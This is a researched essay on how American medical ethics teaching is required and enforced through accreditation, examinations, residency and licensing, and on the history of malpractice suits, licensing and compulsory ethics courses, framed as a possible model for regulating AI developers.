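# Why medical ethics is a mandatory part of clinical training, and what that model offers AI developers

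## What ethics training must doctors have, and who enforces it?

Medical ethics is the body of rules and reasoning for how doctors should treat patients. It covers matters such as consent, confidentiality, honesty and decisions near the end of life. Doctors in the United States and many other countries must study it before they may practise, and a doctor who ignores it can lose a job, a lawsuit or the right to practise. Some people see this as a model for engineers who build AI systems that affect health and safety. Whether it transfers depends on which part they mean, because no single law or body makes American doctors learn ethics. One private accreditor requires medical schools to teach it, another requires hospitals to assess their trainees on it, a national examination tests some of it, and state boards can punish doctors who breach it.

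### The basic terms

An outside body accredits a medical school if its teaching meets published standards. Individual doctors need a licence from a public board to practise, and the board can revoke it. State boards license US-trained doctors only if they graduated from an accredited school, so accreditation, though officially voluntary, is in practice a condition of running a medical school.

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient who sues for it has to show, among other things, that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law requires in a given situation. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own. Trustees owe one to the people whose money they manage, and American courts have often treated doctors as owing patients a similar duty. A surgeon who recommends a needless operation because of a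 financial stake in the clinic may breach this duty even if the surgery is flawless.

Ethics, professionalism and law overlap, but a single case can show how they differ. Suppose a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion that would probably save their life. The law forbids the doctor to transfuse anyway, and a doctor who does so risks being sued for battery. Ethics includes the reasoning behind that rule, which explains why the patient's authority over their own body outweighs the doctor's view of their good. It also covers questions the law leaves open, such as how hard the doctor may press the patient to reconsider. Professionalism is broader and includes everyday conduct. It would be unprofessional for the doctor to accept the refusal but then avoid the patient's bedside, or to write up the notes three days late.

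### Medical school

The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), a private body sponsored by the American Medical Association and the Association of American Medical Colleges, accredits schools that award the MD degree. Osteopathic schools, which award the DO degree, have a separate accreditor. The LCME first required ethics teaching in 1985. It now groups its requirements into 12 standards, each with numbered elements. Element 7.7, "Medical Ethics", requires schools to provide "instruction for medical students in medical ethics and human values" both before students take part in patient care and while they do. Schools must also "require medical students to behave ethically in caring for patients", so passing written tests is not enough.

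LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027 and moves the ethics element from 7.7 to 7.5, under the heading "Professionalism". Schools will have to offer "instruction and experiential learning in professionalism, human values, and medical ethics", and students will have to show professionalism and cultural sensitivity as well as ethical behaviour. Element 7.7 becomes "Systems-Based Practice", which concerns how health care works as a system, so the correct number for the ethics element depends on the edition cited.

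At the same time, element 7.2, "Patient Care", will start requiring schools to teach "the appropriate use of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" in diagnosis and patient management. It places no obligation on the people who build AI.

Element 7.3 currently requires schools to teach the ethical and scientific principles of clinical research, including how to explain research to patients. Its replacement, in the new element 7.1, keeps the scientific principles but omits the ethical ones and how to explain research to patients. Schools may well still teach research ethics under element 7.5, but the standards on curriculum content will no longer mention it. LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2027), a July 2026 draft that would apply from 1 July 2028, leaves elements 7.2 and 7.5 unchanged. The comment period for that part has closed, so the wording looks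 settled for now.

None of these editions sets a number of hours or a list of topics. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) quotes an earlier, more detailed version of the standard, which spelled out honesty, integrity and confidentiality and called for a way to spot breaches, such as faculty observation or reports from patients. Even then, schools chose the topics and teaching methods. *Ethics Curricula in U.S. Medical Schools*, a survey held at Brown University, describes the accreditation guidelines on ethics as vague.

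US medical schools that meet the same accreditation standard can require very different amounts of ethics teaching. In a survey published in 2008, 59 schools gave usable figures for the hours of bioethics teaching they required over four years. The totals ranged from 9 to 125 hours, with a mean of 35.6 and a median of 27.5. The mean was about one per cent of total teaching time. Roughly three quarters of it fell in the first two years, before students spend much time with patients, and the fourth year averaged two hours. Only half of the 125 schools that received the questionnaire answered it, so the averages may be off, but the low response rate doesn't easily explain the wide range.

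Content also varied. Lakhan and colleagues describe an earlier survey of syllabi from schools that required a formal ethics course. It found 39 content areas, of which the average school covered 13. Little seems to have changed since. In *New Ethics Training Approaches Better Prepare Medical Students for Reality*, Kusterbeck (2025) reports on interviews with ethics educators at 11 schools, where contact hours ranged from 6 to 137.5. Most of these schools folded ethics into larger courses, and the educators thought that headings such as professionalism, where the 2027 standards place ethics, had diluted it.

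To keep its accreditation, a medical school writes a self-study, fills in a long data questionnaire and hosts a visiting team, and its students run their own survey. Until January 2026, schools also had to search their curriculum databases for two topics, nutrition and informed consent (a patient's agreement to treatment after learning its risks and alternatives), and report the results in the questionnaire. LCME's *Publications Change Log* (2025) records that the committee then dropped informed consent and narrowed the other search to nutrition as it relates to diabetes. The search was part of the element on monitoring the curriculum, so the change does not excuse schools from teaching consent, but it does remove a specific ethical topic from the evidence they submit.

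A school that performs poorly on an element has a limited time to fix the problem, and in the worst case it loses accreditation. But the committee weighs all the elements of a standard together, so a school is unlikely to close because of a thin ethics course alone. Faculty assess students' behaviour and attitudes as well as their knowledge. In required courses and clinical placements, they also describe each student's performance in writing if they have had enough contact to judge it. If the school wants to hold back or dismiss a student, the student has a right to be notified, see the evidence, respond and appeal.

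### What students learn to do

The teaching is more practical than the word "ethics" may suggest. Lakhan and colleagues give a list that educators drew up in the 1980s, and it still describes the core of the subject. A doctor should know:

- how to obtain consent that is informed and voluntary
- what to do when a patient refuses the recommended treatment
- how to proceed when a patient cannot understand the information well enough to make and communicate a decision
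- when, if ever, it is justifiable to withhold information from a patient
- when it is justifiable to breach confidentiality
- how to care for patients with a poor prognosis
- how to use scarce medical resources wisely

Individual schools add to this. East Carolina University's *Medical Ethics Curriculum* describes a 20-hour course in the first year and a 24-hour course in the second, which have covered topics including abortion, genetic testing, organ donation, research on human subjects and managed care. Students there also practise defending a position on a moral question and study how a doctor's moral, professional and legal obligations relate.

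Many teachers give students a procedure for hard cases. In one common procedure, the four-box method, students sort the facts into medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life, and contextual features such as confidentiality and the allocation of resources. Kusterbeck describes residents at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston applying it to their own patients. Many of the cases they chose involved a patient who was ready to leave hospital but had nowhere safe to go, a problem that medical training has not traditionally covered.

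### The licensing examination

MD students take the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The second step, Step 2 CK, is a one-day test of clinical knowledge that most take before they graduate. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content* allots 10 to 15 per cent of the test to a category that covers legal and ethical issues, professionalism, patient safety and how the health system works. It also classifies questions by the task they set, with 5 to 7 per cent on professionalism, or at most about 22 questions on a test of up to 320.

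Candidates cannot get a licence until they pass the examination. But it yields one overall score, so strong clinical answers can make up for weak ethical ones. It also tests knowledge rather than practice, so a candidate may recognise the right response to a patient who refuses treatment and still handle the real conversation badly.

### Residency

After graduation, a doctor spends several years as a resident, treating patients in a hospital or clinic under supervision. A second private body, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), accredits these programmes, and its standards concern conduct more than coursework. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) requires residents to demonstrate "adherence to ethical principles" and competence in areas that include respect for privacy and autonomy, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and "responsiveness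 to patient needs that supersedes self-interest", which is close to a fiduciary duty.

Senior doctors observe residents directly and evaluate them at the end of each assignment. The programme must also gather evaluations from several kinds of people, such as colleagues and patients. A committee of at least three faculty members reviews the results twice a year and advises the programme director, who draws up a plan for any resident who is not progressing. If the plan fails, the hospital can hold the resident back or dismiss them, provided it follows its own due process rules. At the end of training, the director must verify that the resident has shown the "knowledge, skills, and behaviors necessary to enter autonomous practice". This judgement goes into the resident's permanent record.

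Lakhan and colleagues complained in 2009 that the residency rules demanded ethical behaviour without specifying how programmes should teach it, evaluate it or correct its absence. The present rules do much to address evaluation and correction, though through a general system that evaluates every skill. Each programme still decides how to teach ethics. A proposed rewrite of ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), posted for comment on 8 September, would take effect on 1 July 2028 and would keep the director's final verification.

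### The licence and its renewal

Private bodies largely control the earlier stages, but the state controls licensing. Each state has a medical board, and some have a separate one for osteopathic doctors. State legislatures create the boards, and governors usually appoint the members, who are mostly doctors with a minority from outside the profession. The board checks an applicant's degree, examination results and residency training (most states require at least a year from US graduates) before issuing the licence.

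The state medical board also receives and investigates complaints. After a hearing, it can reprimand a doctor, attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it, and the doctor can challenge the decision in court. Lakhan and colleagues note that boards in all states can and do revoke licences for serious ethical lapses. Separately, a hospital can end a doctor's contract or withdraw permission to treat patients there, and a patient can sue without waiting for the board or hospital to act.

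Doctors in most states must take continuing medical education, meaning courses for practising doctors, to renew their licences. These courses cover ethics unevenly. When Lakhan and colleagues wrote, California required most doctors to study pain management and the care of dying patients, while Florida required study of domestic violence, end-of-life care and medical error. These subjects raise ethical questions, but neither state's list amounted to a course in ethics. A doctor who trained before medical schools taught ethics could practise for a whole career without taking such a course.

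### Two other countries

In the United Kingdom, one national body, the General Medical Council, does much of what accreditors and state boards do in the United States. It sets the outcomes that medical schools must teach towards, keeps the register of doctors, and brings cases before a tribunal that can strike doctors off. British teachers of medical ethics published a consensus statement in 1998 on what the subject should contain. It set out topics, recommended discussing cases, and asked each school to have at least one full-time ethics teacher and to assess ethics as seriously as any other subject. Teachers in Australia and New Zealand published their own statement in 2001. Lakhan and colleagues found no such agreement in the United States.

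Medical ethics can remain optional when the regulator does not insist on it, as in Pakistan. Javaeed (2019), in *Targeted need’s assessment*, reviewed the national medical curriculum and found that its guiding principles treated ethics as optional, with bioethics placed in the third year as part of forensic medicine. Medical educators in Karachi, interviewed for *The current status and challenges of bioethics education in undergraduate medical education*, wanted the regulator to make ethics a condition of accreditation. One said a "danda" (stick) was needed. Another argued that only regulation could drive the change, citing as a precedent the rule that every school must have a physiology department.

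## Did lawsuits turn medicine into a licensed profession?

In the early nineteenth century almost anyone in the United States could practise medicine. By 1910 nearly every state required a licence, and the weakest medical schools were closing. Chinmayi Sharma, a legal scholar who argues that AI engineers should also need licences, writes in a 2025 law review article that doctors "originally professionalized in response to a tidal wave of litigation". In Sharma's account, badly trained doctors injured patients, the patients sued, and the profession raised its standards to win back the public's trust.

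There was a wave of lawsuits, but competition with other kinds of healer explains more about how medicine became a licensed profession. Doctors were asking for licensing laws before the wave began, states repealed such laws while it was rising, and the reforms that lasted came decades later.

### The malpractice wave

*Medical Malpractice in Nineteenth-Century America* (De Ville, 1992) opens with a case from 1829. The town of Salisbury, Connecticut, had hired Dr Asabel Humphrey to vaccinate its residents against smallpox. Humphrey's student punctured Harriet Landon's arm just above the elbow, and her lower arm became almost paralysed. Several witnesses, including a medical school professor, testified that this was a very unusual place to vaccinate, and the jury awarded Landon $500. A writer in the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal* thought the case should astonish every doctor, though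 few doctors would have been surprised by it twenty years later.

Nobody knows how many malpractice suits patients brought, so historians count the decisions that appeal courts published. De Ville found 216 between 1790 and 1900, only five of them from before 1835. From 1790 to 1840 the population more than quadrupled, but appeal courts published seven malpractice decisions. By 1880 the population had roughly tripled from its 1840 level, and the total had reached 93.

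Writers on malpractice often quote a 950 per cent rise in appellate cases between 1840 and 1860. The percentage is large partly because the starting number was tiny. Illinois Court History gives two appellate decisions for 1790 to 1830, 21 for 1830 to 1860 and 117 for 1860 to 1890, and a rise from two to 21 is 950 per cent. Far more cases never reached an appeal court. De Ville considers two estimates of the number of trial suits for every appellate decision, nine and 100, and thinks 100 is closer to the truth, though still rough. In 1860 a medical writer in Ohio wrote that the state had seen more than 200 suits, when its supreme court had reported only two.

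Medical journals began to cover malpractice more often at the same time. The Boston journal and its predecessor covered three malpractice cases between 1812 and 1835, two of them European. Between 1835 and 1865, the journal published 48 reports and editorials on the subject.

Patients also began to sue over less drastic injuries. The earliest reported American appellate decision on malpractice, *Cross v. Guthery* (1794), concerned a Connecticut doctor who amputated a woman's breast. She died three hours later. Her husband sued for £1,000, and the jury awarded him £40. Early suits mostly involved a death, an amputation or a severe deformity. After 1835, the most common suits were over fractures that did not lead to amputation.

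### Why patients began to sue

A change in the law can't explain the rise. William Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the main reference work for American lawyers of the period, already treated a doctor's neglect or unskilful care as a wrong for which the patient could claim damages. The basic test, whether the doctor had used ordinary care, diligence and skill, also stayed much the same.

Malpractice suits became more common partly because religious beliefs changed. People who saw a crippled arm as God's will had little reason to sue over it. Medical Economics' *The malpractice threat* quotes the historian James Mohr on the decline of this "religious fatalism", and De Ville also considers weakening belief in divine providence an important factor. Advances in medicine also led patients to expect more than doctors could deliver.

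Mohr also attributes the lawsuits partly to the lack of licensing standards. No board kept incompetent doctors out or heard complaints, so a lawsuit was one of the few formal ways to hold a doctor to account. This explanation reverses the order of events in Sharma's account.

Competition among doctors made suits easier to bring. Juries relied on other doctors to explain good practice when deciding whether a doctor had been careless. In a crowded market, a rival might be glad to testify against the defendant.

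In *The Malpractice Crisis Turns 175*, Field groups the proposed causes of malpractice litigation into advancing technology, greater standardization and oversight of practice, and expanded professional autonomy. Two of these proposed causes, common standards and autonomy, are usually marks of a profession.

### Why the best-trained doctors faced the most suits

The best-trained doctors were the most exposed to lawsuits, so better training was not a sensible defence against being sued. This was partly because standard surgical textbooks were spreading, and a lawyer could compare what a doctor had done with what the books recommended. That comparison was much harder to make with a bonesetter or herbalist who followed no written system. Successful doctors were probably also more worth suing, since they could afford to pay.

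Surgical progress added to the problem. Earlier in the century, surgeons often amputated after a bad break. By the 1840s, a skilled surgeon could save more of these limbs, but they might heal short, stiff or crooked. The patient could then point to a visible deformity and to textbooks that seemed to prove a better result was possible.

Some leading physicians had at first welcomed malpractice suits. There were no licensing laws to exclude untrained healers, and these physicians hoped the courts would exclude them by making incompetence expensive. They became less enthusiastic as they and their colleagues were sued.

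Frank Hastings Hamilton, a surgeon in Buffalo, New York, responded by collecting the results of many fractures, which the American Medical Association (AMA) published in the 1850s. Hamilton's tables showed that limbs often healed imperfectly even under good care, so a deformity did not by itself prove negligence. Litigation clearly prompted this professional work on standards, but the work served more to lower juries' expectations than to improve treatment.

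### Rival healers and the 1847 code

*Tell Me Mohr*, an excerpt from Mohr's book *Licensed to Practice*, describes a medical market in which anyone could use the title "Dr". Before the Civil War, between two-thirds and three-quarters of physicians were "Regulars", who followed the orthodox teaching of the older medical schools. Their treatments included bleeding and violent purging, and many patients preferred something gentler. Homeopaths gave minute doses of substances that would cause symptoms like the patient's in a healthy person, while Eclectics relied mainly on herbs. These remedies probably did little good, but they seldom did much harm.

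Homeopaths organised the first national medical association in 1844. Leading Regulars founded the AMA three years later to counter their rivals' growing influence. According to Mohr, the AMA at first aimed mainly to improve medical schools, especially their teaching of sciences such as anatomy, chemistry and physiology. The founders hoped this would lead to better care and protect the Regulars' position in the market.

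The AMA adopted a code of ethics in the same year. *Medical Codes and Oaths* (Veatch, 1995) traces much of it to Thomas Percival, an English physician who drafted rules in 1794 to settle a dispute among surgeons, physicians and apothecaries in Manchester, and published an expanded version in 1803. The code's main model was therefore a generation older than the American malpractice wave.

The AMA's code set out ideals of good practice and listed duties that patients and the public owed to doctors, but it also restricted competition. It classed practitioners as quacks if they lacked orthodox training, claimed special ability, used secret remedies or criticised other practitioners. Members could not consult with anyone the local medical society considered in poor standing. If a patient insisted on a homeopath's opinion, the Regular had to withdraw, leaving the patient entirely in the care of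 someone the code treated as unqualified. Before 1870, Regular societies also refused to admit women and Black physicians or consult with them. The AMA dropped the consultation rule in 1903.

Veatch concludes that the code both stated ideals and served to create a monopoly. Veatch explains the AMA's desire for a code mainly by the repeal of licensing laws and the rivalry between schools of medicine, and does not mention lawsuits as a reason. The rule against criticising colleagues may have had the side effect of protecting doctors from lawsuits, since a patient who sued needed one doctor to testify against another. But Percival had given similar advice decades earlier, to protect the profession's reputation.

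### The first licensing laws

Regular physicians had been asking for licensing since the early decades of the republic. By 1830 several states had allowed medical societies to issue licences, but these laws set no specific criteria and imposed no criminal penalty for practising without a licence. In a few states, a licence gave a doctor the right to sue for unpaid fees, though such suits rarely succeeded. During the 1830s and 1840s, rival healers persuaded most of these states to repeal their laws. Louisiana, Massachusetts and Michigan followed in the 1850s, when malpractice suits were already a familiar problem. By 1861 no state had a meaningful medical licensing law.

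Mohr argues that legislators refused mainly because Regulars could not show that their patients did better or that their main rivals were systematically harming people. Homeopaths had a better record against epidemics in the 1840s and 1850s. Legislators therefore had no objective basis for giving one group control of the market.

States began to experiment seriously with regulating medicine in the 1870s. In the early 1880s West Virginia became the first to pass and effectively enforce a strict law, which set educational requirements and made unlicensed practice a crime. Doctors could qualify by holding a degree from a reputable medical college, passing an examination, or having practised in the state for ten years. Frank Dent, an Eclectic, had practised only since 1876, and the state board of health rejected his diploma from an Eclectic college in Cincinnati. He was convicted of practising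 without a licence and took the case to the United States Supreme Court.

In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Court upheld the law, reasoning that patients have to rely on the licence because few can judge a doctor's learning and skill. Other states were then free to adopt similar laws, and by 1900 almost every state had some form of medical licensing. Disputes over licensing could be bitter. In 1891, after five years of quarrelling over licences, George Garrison, the health officer of Wheeling, West Virginia, shot dead George Baird, a former mentor who had helped to pass the law.

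In Mohr's account, liability was one of several things the campaigners wanted to change. Lawyers and military officers already controlled entry to their occupations, disciplined their own members, and were rewarded for effort whatever the result, so a lawyer who lost a case could still collect the fee. AMA doctors wanted a similar legal status, including freedom from responsibility for outcomes. This partly supports Sharma's claim, because it suggests that liability gave doctors a reason to seek legal recognition. But Sharma describes doctors raising their standards to earn trust, whereas in Mohr's account they wanted to escape liability.

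### Scientific medicine and the Flexner report

Regulars eventually gained the scientific evidence they had lacked. Antiseptic surgery spread from the late 1860s, and in 1882 the German physician Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. But many of the benefits to patients came after West Virginia passed its law, so better results cannot fully explain the first strict licence either. Mohr also points to local politics, since West Virginia was a new state where political power was unusually concentrated and legislators had to work out every policy afresh. Still, as medicine became more effective, it became easier to justify requiring a scientific education, which many schools could not provide.

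In 1910 the Carnegie Foundation published a report on medical education by Abraham Flexner, an educator who was not a doctor. He surveyed all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada and found many with low entrance requirements, poor laboratories and little access to hospital patients. He recommended closing most of the schools. His report became the best-known document in the reform of American medical education, but the reform was already under way. The AMA's education council had been inspecting schools, state boards had been raising their requirements, and the number of American schools had fallen from about 160 in 1906 to about 130.

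More schools closed or merged after the report, including most of those that trained Black doctors. Flexner based his case for reform on the state of scientific teaching and an oversupply of poorly trained doctors, and malpractice suits played little part in it.

### Comparing the dates

| Period | Malpractice suits | Steps towards a licensed profession |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1835 | Rare, with five appellate decisions since 1790 | Some states let medical societies issue licences with little legal force |
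| 1835–1861 | Rise sharply and become a regular subject in medical journals | Regulars found the AMA and adopt its code; states repeal their weak licensing laws |
| 1861–1889 | Continue to outpace population growth | States experiment with regulation; West Virginia enforces a strict law; the Supreme Court upholds it |
| 1890–1910 | Continue to rise | Licensing spreads to almost every state; weak medical schools close; Flexner reports |

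Only the AMA and its code date from the first surge of lawsuits, and both had other purposes. States were still repealing weak licensing laws in the 1850s, when they should have been passing stricter ones if litigation had been the main force behind licensing. Flexner's report came some 70 years after the surge began. The most direct responses to litigation were narrower, such as Hamilton's fracture tables and the schemes that state medical societies set up from around 1900 to defend members in court.

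For this history, Sharma cites mostly De Ville, whose main subject is why patients sued. Mohr, who writes about licensing itself, describes it as a long campaign by educated Regulars to defeat their rivals and base medicine on science, with relief from liability as one of the attractions. Lawsuits may well have made that campaign feel more urgent, but they did not start it, and they did not persuade legislators to require licenses during the first wave of suits.

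Professionalization did not end the suits either. De Ville compares appellate decisions with population growth up to 1950 and finds that malpractice cases grew faster than the population in every period after 1840, including the decades after states had licensed doctors and the weakest schools had closed.

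## Why did ethics teaching become compulsory in the 1980s?

For most of medicine's history, students learned ethics by working under an older doctor and copying what they saw. State licensing and the closure of weak schools did little to change this. Medical schools began teaching ethics widely as a separate subject only around 1970, and the LCME, which accredits them, first required it in 1985.

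The people behind the requirement gave reasons other than lawsuits, and most schools taught some ethics before they had to. Those fifteen years did include two malpractice insurance crises, so the timing fits a lawsuit explanation better than it does in the nineteenth century. Liability had a clearer effect on the courses doctors take after they qualify.

### From elective to requirement

In 1974 Robert Veatch, the historian of medical codes, and a colleague surveyed medical schools about their ethics teaching. Of the 107 schools that replied, 97 taught medical ethics, but only six required students to study it. *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, also cites a 1982 study in which most doctors said they had never been formally taught clinical ethics, and many felt poorly prepared for common ethical problems.

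Later surveys counted different things, so their results don't form a single trend. The figures below come from *Bioethics Education* and Lakhan and colleagues.

| Year | Schools covered | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 107 that replied | 97 taught medical ethics; 6 required it |
| 1985 | Those that replied | 84 per cent taught "human values" in the first two years, 34 per cent in the last two |
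| 1989 | 127 | 43 had a separate required ethics course; 100 covered ethics within other courses |
| 2000 | 125 | 46 had a separate required ethics course; 104 taught ethics as part of a required course; 44 offered a separate elective |

Between 1974 and 2000, ethics went from a subject nearly every student could avoid to one that most had to study. Separate ethics courses spread much less. About 34 per cent of schools required one in 1989, four years after the LCME acted, and 37 per cent in 2000. Most schools seem to have met the new standard by teaching ethics within courses on other subjects.

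The figure was much higher in another survey from 2000, in which 79 per cent of the schools that replied said they required a formal ethics course. More than a quarter of schools did not reply, and some of those that did may have counted a combined course as a formal one.

### Which school came first?

In *Ethics Education in U.S. Medical Schools' Curricula*, Pierson names Johns Hopkins as the first medical school to include ethics in its curriculum, in 1977. That can't be right if the 1974 survey is even roughly accurate, because 97 schools were already teaching the subject and six required it. Pierson's date may be when Johns Hopkins started its own course.

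Penn State has a better claim to being first. Its medical school opened in 1967 with a department of humanities, which was unusual. According to *Bioethics Education*, it led the medical schools that hired philosophers, theologians and other humanities scholars in the early 1970s. These schools offered ethics courses first as electives and later as requirements. Penn State was probably the first to build a modern ethics programme, though another of the six schools may have been the first to make a course compulsory.

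### The DeCamp report and the LCME standard

In January 1985 ten scholars proposed a minimum ethics curriculum for every American medical school. Their article, *Basic Curricular Goals in Medical Ethics* (Culver, Clouser and colleagues, 1985), became known as the DeCamp report, after the foundation that supported the work. The scholars were mainly concerned that ethics teaching, which had grown greatly over the previous fifteen years, varied so much that a dean might conclude no model was fit to be a national standard.

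One of the curriculum's seven items was recognising the moral aspects of medical practice. The other six were practical skills listed earlier, from obtaining consent to caring for patients with a poor prognosis.

The group left out abortion, the financial side of medicine (including fair access to care) and doctors' duties to society, because there was no consensus on them. A 1989 adaptation for residents added the wise use of medical resources. The later British and Australian statements covered both resources and the doctor's role in society.

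The LCME adopted its standard the same year. Schools now had to teach "ethical, behavioral, and socioeconomic subjects pertinent to medicine". The standard used *must* for this broad group of subjects, but only *should* for presenting material on medical ethics and human values.

The DeCamp report is unlikely to have led to the standard, because drafting began before the report was published. It appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 24 January 1985. On the same day, a board of medical school deans met in Washington to discuss, among other things, the LCME's new standards, which were already in their twelfth draft. Several of the people who wrote the report were well known in the field and could have influenced the drafting in other ways.

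The deans belonged to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), one of the LCME's two sponsors. According to the minutes in the AAMC's *Council of Deans Administrative Board Meeting* (1985), the LCME's secretary, James Schofield, noted that the draft closely matched a recent AAMC report on the general education of doctors. A panel had spent three years on that report, which recommended that schools give skills, values and attitudes at least as much weight as factual knowledge.

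One of the deans, Richard Moy, had suggested going further by having the LCME require each school to define the knowledge, skills, attitudes and professional behaviour it expected of graduates, and to show that it could assess them. Several board members doubted that many schools could do this. Malpractice did not come up in this discussion, though elsewhere in the meeting the deans endorsed a compensation scheme for people harmed by childhood vaccines.

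According to the AAMC's annual report for 1984–85, accreditation assures the public and the profession that graduates meet reasonable national standards, students that their education will be useful, and institutions that they are spending their money sensibly. The report gives no separate reason for requiring ethics, so the LCME's motive must be partly inferred. The surrounding discussion suggests that ethics came in as part of a general attempt to broaden medical education.

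The profession also wanted to keep control of the curriculum. In the mid-1980s some states began to set educational requirements for licence applicants, after a scandal over fraudulent degrees from medical schools in the Dominican Republic. The AAMC complained that these rules also restricted accredited American schools. In 1985 the Federation of State Medical Boards urged legislatures not to dictate the details of the curriculum, which it believed faculties and the accreditor should decide. This helps explain why ethics became an accreditation standard rather than a statutory duty.

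### Research scandals

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published 22 examples of medical research that had endangered its subjects, often without their informed consent. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients. Six years later the Associated Press revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama since 1932. The researchers withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

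Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission on the protection of research subjects. The commission's Belmont report (1979) set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice.

The National Academies' *Systematic Approaches To Bioethics* calls the commission the most important stimulus to academic bioethics, the scholarly study of ethical questions in medicine and biology. Two of the commission's eleven members had trained in theological ethics. It hired a philosopher as a consultant and commissioned essays from many more scholars, who might otherwise have kept working on more abstract problems.

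The commission's work soon reached medical students through textbooks. Tom Beauchamp, who helped draft the Belmont report, wrote with James Childress one of the most widely used medical ethics texts. It is organised around four principles that overlap heavily with the commission's three.

Still, 97 schools were already teaching ethics in the year Congress created the commission. Beecher's article and the Tuskegee revelations may have encouraged some of them, but the commission came too late to have done so. The DeCamp group was not responding directly to the scandals either, since none of its seven items is specifically about research. The scandals did more to create a field of scholars and a common vocabulary than to make the subject compulsory in medical schools.

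### New technology and the Quinlan case

Dialysis, organ transplants and mechanical ventilators gave doctors new choices. A ventilator could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that such patients should count as dead. Other patients had severe brain damage but were clearly alive, and what doctors owed them was much less obvious.

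Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing in April 1975. She never regained consciousness, and doctors in New Jersey kept her on a ventilator. Her parents asked the doctors to remove it, but the doctors refused. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that her father, as her guardian, could have the ventilator withdrawn if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable prospect of recovering awareness. After it was removed, she breathed unaided and lived until 1985.

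Liability played a part in the Quinlan case. The court worried that fear of lawsuits and prosecution could distort doctors' judgement about dying patients, and it protected those who followed its procedure. But Quinlan's father was asking for permission to stop his daughter's treatment, not for damages over careless treatment. The case showed that even a competent doctor might not know what to do.

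What early ethics courses taught is good evidence that technology helped make them compulsory. According to *Bioethics Education*, the courses concentrated on the beginning and end of life and on new technology, at the expense of everyday practice. Three of the seven DeCamp items cover refusal of treatment, patients who cannot decide for themselves and patients with a poor prognosis, all of which were central to cases like Quinlan's.

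Lakhan and colleagues quote a 1989 review that lists "new technical capabilities", including genetic screening, among the reasons for the growing interest in ethics. The review also lists changes in society and new legal and regulatory control over a complex network of providers and insurers, which covers much more than malpractice. It gives the view of educators looking back, not that of the LCME.

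### The philosophers and theologians

New dilemmas don't explain why medical schools responded with courses, since the schools could have kept leaving ethics to senior doctors on the wards. But from the late 1960s, they began to appoint people to teach and write about ethics, most of them philosophers and theologians rather than doctors.

Until then, academic philosophers in the United States had mostly avoided practical moral questions and studied the meaning of words such as "right" and "good". The civil rights movement and the Vietnam War drew many of them to these questions. Two bioethics research centres, now known as the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, opened in 1969 and 1970.

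The new teachers shaped both the courses and the case for requiring them. They used lectures and seminars, instead of learning by example, to teach students to apply concepts such as autonomy. Six of the ten DeCamp authors were philosophers or theologians, including K. Danner Clouser, who taught at Penn State's medical school. They knew the subject well, but their profession would also benefit if every medical school had to teach it.

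Some doctors questioned whether outsiders such as philosophers should lead the teaching. Mark Siegler, a physician and another DeCamp author, argued that clinical experience was essential to understanding ethical problems on the wards. Supporters of the philosophers replied that a medical degree did not train anyone to analyse a moral argument. Most educators eventually accepted that both groups were needed. The shortage of trained teachers slowed the subject's spread more than this dispute did.

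The appointments best explain why ethics became a taught subject, and they came early enough to account for the 97 schools in 1974. But schools would have had less reason to hire these people without the new technology and the public arguments about medicine, so the causes are hard to separate.

### The malpractice crises

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Understanding the First Malpractice Crisis of the 21st Century* identifies three periods when professional liability insurance became a widespread concern: the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and 2002–03. Each time, premiums rose, doctors and lawyers blamed each other, and legislatures debated limits on lawsuits. In 1975, for example, California capped pain-and-suffering damages in malpractice cases at $250,000. Legislators intended such limits to reduce the cost of insuring doctors, not to improve doctors' ethics.

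Pierson attributes the rise of ethics teaching partly to several prominent lawsuits in the 1970s over allegedly unethical behaviour by doctors, but doesn't name them. The best-known medical cases of the decade included the Quinlan case and a suit on behalf of the Tuskegee men, which the government settled in 1974. These were legal disputes about ethics, but they had little to do with the ordinary claims of careless treatment that drove up malpractice premiums.

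Ordinary malpractice claims also give a medical school little reason to teach ethics. In Massachusetts between 1994 and 2003, obstetricians, orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons were among the doctors who faced a disproportionate share of claims. Claims against radiologists surged, probably because of missed cancers, and an ethics course doesn't teach radiologists to read mammograms.

Informed consent is the main exception. By the 1970s, American courts let patients sue over risks that a doctor hadn't disclosed, and consent was one of the seven DeCamp items. A dean worried about lawsuits would have had a practical reason to make sure students learned it.

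But medical schools in other countries were also moving toward teaching ethics. Britain's General Medical Council set up a committee on ethics teaching in 1984, and its 1987 Pond report recommended that schools encourage it. By 1991, 15 of Canada's 16 medical schools taught ethics and examined students on it in some form. Patients in both countries sued their doctors far less often than Americans did, so an American insurance crisis is unlikely to be the main reason all three countries made the change.

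Liability therefore explains little of why ethics became compulsory for medical students. It gave schools a reason to teach consent and may have made some deans more receptive to the rest of the ethics curriculum. But liability does not appear in the concern stated in the DeCamp report or in the deans' discussion of the LCME standards.

### Residents

Residency programmes were slower to adopt ethics teaching, even though residents are the first trainees to take real responsibility for decisions about patients. In 1984 researchers found that 40 per cent of internal medicine residencies gave no formal teaching in clinical ethics. The main push came from two private bodies that certify specialists, the American Board of Internal Medicine and the American Board of Pediatrics. Each published a report on the subject during the 1980s, and other specialty boards followed.

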